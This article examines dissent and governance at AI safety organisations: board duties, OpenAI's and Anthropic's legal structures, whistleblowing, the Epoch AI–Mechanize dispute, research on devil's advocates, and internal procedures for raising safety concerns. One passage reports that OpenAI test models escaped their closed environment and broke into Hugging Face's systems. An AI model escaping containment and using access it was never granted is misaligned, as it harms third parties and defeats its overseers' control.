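# Internal dissent and board conflicts at AI safety organisations

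## AI safety organisations, their boards and the ways staff can object

AI safety organisations are nonprofits, charities and companies whose stated purpose includes making advanced artificial intelligence safe or informing decisions about its risks. Some build AI, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Others study the technology or advise on it, including Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI's progress, and the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. Many staff joined because they believed in their organisation's purpose, and they disagree about what it requires of them. Such disagreements have led to resignations, open letters and lawsuits. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

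Who can settle a quarrel of this kind, and on what grounds, depends first on the organisation's legal form.

### Legal forms

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a federal jury in Oakland, California, in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Schizer testified that a for-profit company pursues profits for its owners, while a nonprofit pursues its mission, the purpose written into its founding documents (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyers attacked his credentials, but his description of nonprofits agrees with what regulators publish.

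A charity has no owners, and under the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, its assets must always be used for its charitable purposes. Directors who no longer want to run the charity may dissolve it, but they must give its assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. English law, which applies to charities such as the Alan Turing Institute, is as strict about purposes. The Charity Commission's *The essential trustee* tells trustees (a charity's board members) to pursue the purposes for which the charity exists "and no other purpose". It also warns them not to rely on a mission statement when they check what the charity may do, because the governing document determines this and a summary may be less precise.

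A nonprofit can also control a company that takes investors' money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised both in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. Only the Foundation has this right, whatever its shareholding. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, confuses ownership with control when he concludes from these figures that the nonprofit gave up nearly three quarters of its control.

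Ebrahim also objected that the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves, since all but one of them also sat on the company's board. This objection is harder to answer. A critical review by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) found the same overlap in September 2026. It also cited trial testimony by Zico Kolter, the director who sits only on the Foundation's board and chairs its safety committee. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback.

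OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and Anthropic also has a trust with a say in choosing directors. In California a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit, but in Delaware, the legal home of both companies, it is a for-profit business. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. Directors largely decide how to weigh the three. The statute treats them as having done their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the public the company is meant to benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less,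 can sue to enforce the balance. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders. OpenAI must publish a report every year, a concession the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in 2025.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and its courts first ruled on the duties of such a company's directors in July 2026. According to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), MPower Financing was short of cash and accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved it. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. The Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such single-minded duty, and dismissed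 the claim. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues expect the ruling to give informed and disinterested boards considerable protection and flexibility.

That flexibility lets a board accept lower profits for the sake of safety without fear of its stockholders, but it also protects a board that favours profit, and an employee worried about safety has no standing to object. The attorneys general also insisted on a tighter rule for OpenAI's directors, who may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. By contrast, Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors may consider other people's interests only as a means to long-term stockholder value.

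### What a board does

In Schizer's account, a board of directors oversees the officers and employees who run the organisation, and one of its most important tasks is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's work. If the board concludes that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, it may properly dismiss them. Staff who object to a project therefore deal with managers first, and the directors learn of the objection only if somebody tells them. Most charity directors are unpaid volunteers, and they depend on the executives they supervise for much of what they know. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, testified that its structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed.

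Directors owe the organisation what lawyers call fiduciary duties. Schizer named three: care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission.

The duty of care requires directors to be as attentive as an ordinarily prudent person would be in the same position, and to make reasonable inquiries. California's guide advises them to use their own judgment instead of simply adopting management's recommendations, and to ask to postpone a decision when they need more time to deliberate. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in the organisation's best interest and not use their position for personal gain. A director whose private interests run against the organisation's has a conflict of interest.

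Fidelity to the mission is also called the "duty of obedience". The New York Attorney General (2026) tells board members that this means ensuring the organisation complies with the law and with its own mission, governance documents and internal policies. Including internal policies matters for AI because an organisation's own safety procedure may be stricter than any statute. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer did not say whether this had happened, but he said that if it had, the board could not accept the conduct, even if the model later proved safe.

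Directors owe all these duties to the organisation and its purpose, so a director who listens to a worried employee, looks into the matter and then sides with management has not breached any of them.

### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about what the mission means. Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filing for 2024, and took this as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profit above safety. A tax form is weaker evidence than a founding document, and OpenAI still states on its website that the mission requires advances in safety.

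Other disputes are over strategy, between people who agree on the mission. Musk repeatedly tried to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. Altman testified that this would not have aligned with the mission (Fortune, 2026). Disputes can also concern a leader's conduct. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. Still others are over money, staff and computing power. Late in 2024, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), that it was dissolving her team.

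Different people have the authority to settle different kinds of dispute. Managers normally decide budgets and strategy, with oversight from the board. Only the board can deal with a chief executive's conduct, because no one on the staff outranks the chief executive. The board also interprets the mission, although a state attorney general can challenge a charity's interpretation in court.

In practice these kinds of dispute overlap, and people have reasons to recast one as another. A manager can refuse a request for more staff by citing other priorities, but a claim that the organisation has abandoned its mission is harder to dismiss because it engages the directors' legal duties. Campbell moved from resources to mission in her testimony when she said the mission would be difficult to achieve without her team's work. OpenAI's lawyer replied with his own argument about resources, that AI development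 needs enormous computing power. Campbell agreed that commercial products did, but thought the mission did not necessarily require it.

The falling-out between OpenAI's founders also mixed principle with money and control. In late 2017 they were negotiating over the nonprofit's future and how to pay for its computing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). By the time of the trial, each side described those years as a contest over principle. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control.

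### Voice, exit and disclosure

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave gives a complaint more force, but if the most dissatisfied people leave first, the organisation loses those most likely to speak up. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work.

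Many departures from AI companies follow unsuccessful internal objections. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how a former researcher spent months trying to stop Google from signing a military AI deal and to hold Google DeepMind to its commitment against supporting autonomous weapons. The researcher asked many senior and respected people to act, and nearly all declined.

Telling outsiders is a third route. Hirschman counted appeals to public opinion as a form of voice, but an employee who calls a journalist may breach a confidentiality agreement, which a complaint to a manager rarely does. A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their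 concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked on how few details they offered, which those agreements partly explain.

Evidence from other industries suggests that whistleblowers tend to turn to people outside their organisation as they make further reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, with the range reflecting cases with missing information, and between 43% and 57% saw their career prospects suffer. The sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers and included only one case at a nonprofit, so these percentages are a poor guide to the odds facing an employee of a small research institute.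 The shift towards outside reporting is better supported, because earlier research without the bias towards famous cases also found it.

### Why these disputes are hard to settle

The conduct that alarms staff at AI companies is often legal, whereas a whistleblower in banking or medicine can usually point to a broken law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be risky without violating any existing law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the signatories of the 2024 letter had already complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California has since narrowed this gap with SB 53, a law under which large developers can face penalties for breaking their own published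 safety frameworks.

The worst of the feared harm also lies in the future, and experts disagree about the risk. Some well-known researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe close to zero and others above one half, so two honest colleagues can draw opposite conclusions about a release from the same test results. Smaller harms have already begun. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and had advised that stopping them "was not required". The decision looks poor in hindsight, but an employee who had objected that day would have had only a forecast to set against the responders' judgment. Perhaps for this reason, disputes that begin over danger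 often become disputes about procedure or honesty. Directors and courts can establish whether a review took place or whether an executive misled the board.

A few funders support a large part of the nonprofit side of the AI safety field. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. An employee who leaves one organisation after a dispute may find that the next one relies on the same funders, so leaving is less of an escape than it would be in a larger industry.

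At the companies, the pressure not to object comes from owning shares. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and employees own part of it. Before a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI's exit papers tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised for this condition and undertook not to enforce it. Even without such a condition, a large shareholding gives its owner a reason to think well of the company's plans. Directors may have the same incentive, since under the Delaware statute, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public benefit.

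## Should an organisation keep staff who reject its premises? The dispute over Epoch AI

An organisation can avoid some internal disagreements by hiring people who already share its view of AI's dangers, or it can hire able people whatever they think. Epoch AI hired people with many different views. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. This dismayed many people who had thought of Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safe, and a public argument followed over whether Epoch should have employed the three.

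Epoch is a nonprofit that began work in 2022. It tracks AI models and computing hardware, builds benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) and studies how fast AI is advancing. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that its mission is to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. Epoch sells some research to companies and governments, but most of its money comes from grants and donations, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Much of the money comes from donors who worry about AI risk, above all Coefficient Giving.

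Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI agents could practise people's jobs. Its founders expected enormous economic growth to follow and wanted it as soon as possible. Critics thought the plan looked close to the benchmark work that Epoch had been doing with charitable money. Besiroglu's involvement upset them most because he had co-founded Epoch and been its associate director from the start. Epoch shared the announcement on social media and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as approval.

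### The charge and the replies

Barnett reported that a prominent member of the effective altruism movement had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the AI safety field's staff and donors come from it. One critic explained the insult by arguing that Barnett had accepted money from people who wanted to make AI safer and was now using the results to speed AI up. The critic admitted not knowing which results Mechanize was using.

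Barnett denied the charge, saying that he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had raised its own money, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had paid his salary contained no condition about slowing AI. He also called it absurd that an employee should owe lasting obedience to the opinions of a former employer's donors. A critic replied that he could interpret "meaningful" very loosely. Another commenter leaned towards thinking he had done nothing wrong, but said he had argued against too extreme a version of the obligation, which might last a year or two rather than for life.

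Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that grant money or Epoch's property had gone into Mechanize, so the accusation of misused funds remains unsupported. Mechanize's founders surely left Epoch with skills, a reputation and a good understanding of where AI was heading, but people take such things from every job. Whether it was wrong to use them to start Mechanize depends on what the founders had led others to expect.

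Another complaint was about trust. Forecasters learn a good deal from people who talk to them freely, and one critic argued that those people will say less if a forecaster could leave and build a business on what they were told. This would harm other research groups as well as Epoch. The argument is plausible, but the critic gave no example of anyone who had stopped talking.

Sevilla's own opinions added to the anger. During the dispute he wrote that on balance he supported faster development of AI, "so we can benefit earlier from it". He put the chance that AI would turn out bad for humans overall at 15%, and he worried less about a violent takeover by AI than about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence. He also said that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit, since a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to his older relatives' health. Some readers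 concluded that reducing catastrophic risk was no longer a main reason for his work. Sevilla answered that he had stayed at Epoch despite opportunities at major AI laboratories because he thought its work did more good. He added that his views were his own and that his staff held many others.

In Epoch AI's June 2025 statement, Sevilla wrote that it was "not a company incubator", but that staff would naturally sometimes grow in their own directions. He said Epoch was glad to employ people with different beliefs as long as their paths fitted its mission, and to part ways when they no longer did. Besiroglu and three other employees, by his count, had left for Mechanize. He also pointed to an earlier departure in the opposite direction, when another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to create Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming against their developers and users.

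### The main funder stayed

One critic predicted that the affair would make it harder for Epoch to raise money, because donors worried about AI risk now had less reason to support it. According to Epoch AI's published list of grants, Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, the month of the departures. A grant of that size usually takes months to arrange, so it is poor evidence of how the funder reacted.

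The later entries are better evidence. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computing, and $22,732,096 in October. The October grant alone exceeded the total of about $21.8 million it had given Epoch from 2022 to April 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to work on AI risk, made two smaller grants in 2026.

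The prediction was therefore wrong about Coefficient Giving, the donor that mattered most. Its grants show that a research group can lose senior staff to a venture its supporters strongly disapprove of and still keep its largest supporter, presumably because that supporter values the research. The grants do not show what Coefficient Giving thought of Mechanize, or whether it asked Epoch for new safeguards in return.

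### Facts and goals

The critics and defenders often had different kinds of disagreement in mind. Some disagreements are about facts, such as when AI will be able to do most jobs or how likely it is to escape human control, and evidence bears on these even if it arrives slowly. Others are about goals, such as how much risk to future generations is acceptable in exchange for curing people who are ill now, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about these.

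Sevilla imagined that waiting 100 years would reduce the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He said he would not wait, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then, but would seriously consider it if waiting cut the risk a hundredfold. He did not think the world faced any such choice. But because the example fixes the odds, anyone who would wait the century disagrees with him about values, and further data from Epoch could not resolve that disagreement.

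An organisation that studies AI can often leave this kind of disagreement unresolved, because staff can count chips accurately whether they long for automation or dread it. Epoch AI describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and reports that its staff are split. It accepts projects that may speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose is public understanding.

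This makes it doubtful that the founders of Mechanize had rejected Epoch's premises, though they had rejected those of many of its donors. Defenders said that Epoch had always been trying to understand AI and had never promised to slow it down. Critics replied that it had raised money and advertised jobs among effective altruists, as recently as December 2024, without warning them that its staff might not share their worries. Both could be right, because an organisation may state a neutral mission but suggest otherwise by its choice of audience. Donors who relied on that impression had some reason to feel misled, though they could also have asked Epoch whether its staff shared their worries.

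### Hiring for shared premises

People who want AI safety organisations to screen for agreement argue that staff keep the training, contacts and reputation they gain from a job when they leave. In their view, an employer should therefore consider how staff are likely to use these later, as well as how well they will work now. One commenter compared the case to a young lawyer who spends several years learning the trade at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company for much better pay.

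Financial incentives strengthen the argument. Researchers who conclude that AI is safe have a wider choice of lucrative work than those who conclude it is dangerous, because they can join or found AI companies. Once they do, they have a financial reason not to change their minds. A group that hires without regard to belief may gradually lose its optimists to industry, and outsiders may wonder how much the prospect of such a move influenced those researchers' forecasts.

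Some advocates of screening accepted a range of opinions. The critic who made the fullest case for it said that forecasting groups need varied views to counter bias, and that an honest, wise and responsible person might deserve a job despite holding opposite beliefs. Another noted that someone can expect powerful AI to take decades, or think catastrophe unlikely, and still oppose speeding up AI development.

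Such a screen might not have prevented Mechanize, because Besiroglu helped to found Epoch and had no earlier employer there to interview him. Sevilla says that he co-founded Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and grew more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. An interviewer can only find out what a candidate believes at the time. To keep its staff in agreement, a research organisation would have to part with people whom its own findings had persuaded, and the remaining staff would notice which findings were safe to report.

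Concern about AI risk is also a poor guide to what people will go on to build. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic took the dangers very seriously and would have passed a test for such concern, yet their company now trains some of the most capable models in the world.

Some critics of Epoch proposed controlling its projects instead. They thought its leaders should have turned down work likely to help AI developers more than the public, such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, and should have been slower to give authority to people with poor judgement about such things. This is easier for an employer, which can judge a proposal more reliably than it can predict what a person will do. Choosing projects this way is still hard for a group that measures AI, because a good measure of progress also helps developers make progress. Sevilla concedes that many of Epoch's projects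 may advance the technology.

Screening makes more sense where the job requires the belief. A group campaigning for a halt to AI development can hardly employ a spokesperson who wants it to go faster. An employee who decides whether a dangerous model is ready for release needs to care about the danger. Accuracy matters much more than concern about the danger for someone estimating how much computing power a laboratory has.

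### Welcoming disagreement

If a forecasting group hires only people who expect powerful AI soon, its forecasts will tend to match what the recruiters already believed, so outsiders can learn little from them. A forecast is more credible when colleagues who expected a different answer have tried and failed to find a mistake in it. One Epoch employee warned during the dispute that screening would create an intellectual bubble, and that it would be bad for people worried about AI to rely only on forecasts by committed advocates.

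Epoch's readership gives this argument some support. Sevilla noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two of the best-known warnings about rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, and *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner also donated $200,000 to Epoch in January 2025 towards a new benchmark.

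However, disagreement need not come from staff. Epoch publishes most of its data, so anyone who distrusts a figure can challenge it. Outside critics are a real safeguard, but they see the work only after the staff have decided what to measure and which results to report. An organisation of like-minded people might try to fill that gap by appointing a colleague as devil's advocate, which would give it the benefit of dissent without employing someone who rejects its premises.

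Psychologists have tested whether this works. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the experimenters could script every message. All the participants favoured a low award, under $150,000. Some then read arguments from a group member who wanted a high one. Others read the same arguments but were told that the experimenter had asked this member to play devil's advocate.

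Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who believed they faced a real dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and weighed both sides. Although the devil's advocate was meant to unsettle participants' views, those who faced one produced more thoughts defending their initial position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make the devil's advocate more convincing. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same prepared comments each time. The other members believed the accomplice was either a genuine dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion they did not know, one who privately agreed with the majority, or one who believed the case she was making. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the genuine dissenter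 increased the number and quality of their solutions, and the devil's advocate who believed her own case did no better than the other two.

That last result matters most for an employer. The accomplice in the "genuine" condition was acting too, so her wording and conviction were the same throughout. The only difference was whether the group thought somebody had asked her to object. On this evidence, a manager who asks the office sceptic to "put the other side" at a meeting may lose much of the benefit of the sceptic objecting unprompted. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they know that nothing they say can change the role-player's position.

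*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers asked each person which of several options they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either all members agreed or one differed from the other two. Half of the conditions also used a devil's advocate. The experiment measured a common bias, in which groups mostly look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. Confidence explained part of the effect, which fits the idea that people who find themselves in agreement feel surer and check less.

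In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups did better when their members disagreed at the start. Knowledge is divided in a similar way in AI forecasting, where one colleague knows about chips, another about algorithms and a third about electricity.

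Devil's advocates can still be useful. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon in which groups solved a murder mystery from scattered clues. Groups with a devil's advocate did much better than groups with no dissent at all, which is an easier standard than Nemeth's. The advocate also had a looser job, which was to question assumptions and encourage different thinking. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined groups that kept putting money into a losing investment. They did so less when they had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. An appointed critic may be worth having where there is no other, and may help real dissenters get a hearing, but the experiments give little reason to think that an appointed critic can replace real dissenters.

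### What disagreement costs a team

These experiments lasted for a single task, but colleagues who disagree have to go on working together. In *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013), de Wit presents an analysis combining 116 studies of 8,880 groups, first published with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn in 2012. It distinguishes between conflict over the content of the work, over relationships, and over process, meaning who does what and how. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun repeated the analysis with 268 samples and added conflict over status. The table gives the average correlation between each type of conflict and team performance. Zero would mean no relation, and a negative figure means that teams with more of that conflict tended to perform worse.

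| Conflict over | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the work | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Personal relationships | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status | – | −0.38 |

On average, disagreement about the work itself is thus associated with slightly worse performance at most, but the relation varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings. Two conditions seem to matter for a research group. The correlation was less negative when researchers judged teams by the quality of their decisions instead of their general effectiveness, and more negative when arguments about the work came together with personal hostility, as they often do. In de Wit's data, even conflict confined to the work was associated with markedly lower trust (−0.45) and lower commitment to the group (−0.31).

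Most of these studies were observational, so some of the teams may have quarrelled because they were failing. They also relied on members to report conflict, so they may have largely missed sceptics whose colleagues enjoyed the argument.

Boards have only weak evidence that disagreement does less harm among leaders than among other staff. De Wit found a correlation of 0.09 between conflict over the work and performance in top management teams, against −0.21 in teams lower down. But the figure for top teams was too close to zero to rule out chance, and Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between top teams and others in a larger collection of studies.

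Many of the teams in both collections consisted of students. Of the 95 results that de Wit used for conflict over the work, 35 came from a laboratory or classroom. The use of students, a common reason to doubt such research, is less of a concern here because Yuan and colleagues found that student teams did not differ noticeably from other teams, and the experiment on biased searching used working adults.

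A more important difference is that employees of an AI safety organisation may disagree about whether its work ought to be done, whereas students with a murder to solve and managers with a budget to spend accept their task. De Wit counts differences in norms and values as relationship conflict, which is fairly consistently harmful, and people who took a job out of conviction probably feel such differences more keenly than most. The findings in favour of dissent apply best to disagreement about facts among people making joint estimates, which is much of Epoch's work. They are a weak argument for employing people who disagree about goals, unless the organisation can keep those goals out of the daily work, as Epoch tries to do.

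None of the studies followed people after they left the group. Epoch's critics objected to what the founders of Mechanize did after leaving, so evidence about better discussion cannot answer their complaint.

### Restricting what people do afterwards

Some participants in the dispute wanted a middle course, in which an organisation employs people of any opinion but limits what they may later do with its knowledge or money. Other professions have similar rules. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, and many governments bar departing officials for a time from certain jobs in the industries they dealt with. The restrictions on officials guard against apparent as well as actual impropriety, so they apply without proof of wrongdoing.

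A donor's main means of control is the grant agreement, which can specify what the money is for, require the results to be public, and let the donor reclaim unspent money if the purpose changes. The agreement binds the organisation but not an employee who leaves. The donor could insist that the organisation put matching terms in its employment contracts. Without those terms, the donor would have to show that the organisation had misspent the grant, which is difficult when the money was for general support and the organisation delivered the research it had promised.

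One commenter suggested that an organisation in Epoch's position might have to offer unspent money back to its donors. In early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025, so in 2025 it may have spent donations from people who gave with an older understanding of its leaders' views. A refund would be right for a campaign that changed sides, but Epoch has a much stronger case for keeping the money, because it continued to produce the data its donors had paid for even though its director had changed his mind about AI. A funder that dislikes the change can decline to renew its support.

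Employment contracts can make software, datasets and unpublished results the employer's property, and forbid staff to reveal what outsiders told them in confidence. Epoch AI relies on a version of this. It says that if staff want to make money from work they did there, it may negotiate a deal at a fair price. This covers benchmarks and datasets, which a charity should not give away for private profit anyway, but not a researcher's sense of which abilities AI still lacks. Researchers cannot hand back that knowledge, and it may be worth more to a start-up than a benchmark or dataset.

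An employer could control that kind of knowledge only by restricting where staff work next. California, home to much of the AI industry, treats most agreements not to compete with a former employer as void. Where such agreements are lawful, they would be hard to draft, because "accelerating AI" could cover a start-up that sells training data, a post at Anthropic or a published paper on efficient chips. A short paid break before joining an AI company would be easier to define, but a small nonprofit would have to find the money.

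Such a condition would also change who applies. Optimists about AI have the most to lose by promising not to work on it, so they would be the most likely to refuse. The contract would therefore still screen applicants for their beliefs.

An informal norm against using knowledge gained inside an organisation to work against its aims would avoid the courts, but it would also rule out the warnings that former OpenAI employees gave the public about the company. Many of the people who condemned Mechanize were grateful to those employees. A narrower norm, covering only the employer's property and information given in confidence, would leave such critics free to draw on their experience. If Barnett's account of what Mechanize uses is correct, the narrower norm would also have left him and his colleagues free to start the company.

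## Internal procedures for raising and deciding safety disagreements

Most disagreements about safety end in the meetings where they began, because someone changes their mind or a manager decides. A formal procedure matters to employees who have lost an argument and still think the danger is serious, or who are afraid to start one.

OpenAI published its procedure in October 2024, a few months after a damaging public row over its confidentiality agreements, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Anthropic followed in December 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic and xAI had said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that their policies were private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had chosen not to answer.

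### From the researcher to the board

An OpenAI researcher who thinks, for example, that a new model is about to go on sale with weak safeguards can tell the Compliance team at any time under the policy that OpenAI (2026) issued in January. The researcher can also use an anonymous Integrity Line, through which Compliance can ask questions without learning who is answering. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. Together they may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or they may send it to senior executives, to the Safety Advisory Group (staff who advise on whether safeguards are good enough) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the researcher when the review is over.

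The review checks that the right people are deciding with enough information. It does not settle whether the safeguards are weak, and OpenAI stresses that it is not a formal investigation. OpenAI asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether their colleagues decided with good intent and after real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable where experts differ, but a researcher who thinks the decision-makers were honest, well informed and mistaken has no further appeal inside the company. The researcher may still go to a regulator, and OpenAI promises not to punish anyone who does so in good faith.

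OpenAI has a fuller process for misconduct than for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks the investigating team for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may ask the person 30 to 45 days later whether anyone has punished them. Intentional breaches of its AI safety policies count as misconduct, but OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and containing dangerous abilities, among its examples of safety concerns. A skipped test could therefore lead to an investigation or only to a review, depending on whether somebody skipped it on purpose, which the person reporting it may not know. The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review could have begun as either kind of report.

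Anthropic's narrower procedure deals with breaches of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. A Responsible Scaling Officer administers the policy. The table compares the procedure with OpenAI's handling of safety concerns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Any risk of harm from OpenAI's AI | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
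| Who receives the report | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| What the person hears back | That the review has ended | The Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify |
| When the board learns of it | If the reviewers decide to send it up | Every quarter, or promptly if Anthropic confirms a breach with a material safety risk |

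OpenAI's directors may never hear of a concern that Compliance considers settled, whereas Anthropic's directors receive updates on every kind of reported breach, including those the company could not substantiate. A report about the conduct of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director, but the policy does not require that director to be independent.

A researcher who thinks Anthropic is following its policy, but that the policy is too weak, has no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. In March 2026, Anthropic also announced an informal way for staff to ask whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

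Staff objections can also reach Anthropic's directors through the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain why it thinks the risks of its models are acceptable. Staff criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate. They must send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing directors. The directors can therefore read objections that the chief executive has rejected, but only after the decision. They must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would pose much of the risk anyway.

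### What outside reviewers found

In January 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's new policy on raising concerns. AIWI called it the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs. The new policy fully or partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI had worried that OpenAI's lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company, played too large a part in handling complaints, and it welcomed the larger role for Compliance. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the changes cannot all be attributed to AIWI.

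AIWI found no way for a person who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or to go directly to the board's safety committee. It could not tell how independent Compliance was of the lawyers and executives. It also noted that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable where no statute supports it. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down, but an employee who is nervous about raising a concern can rely only on the document.

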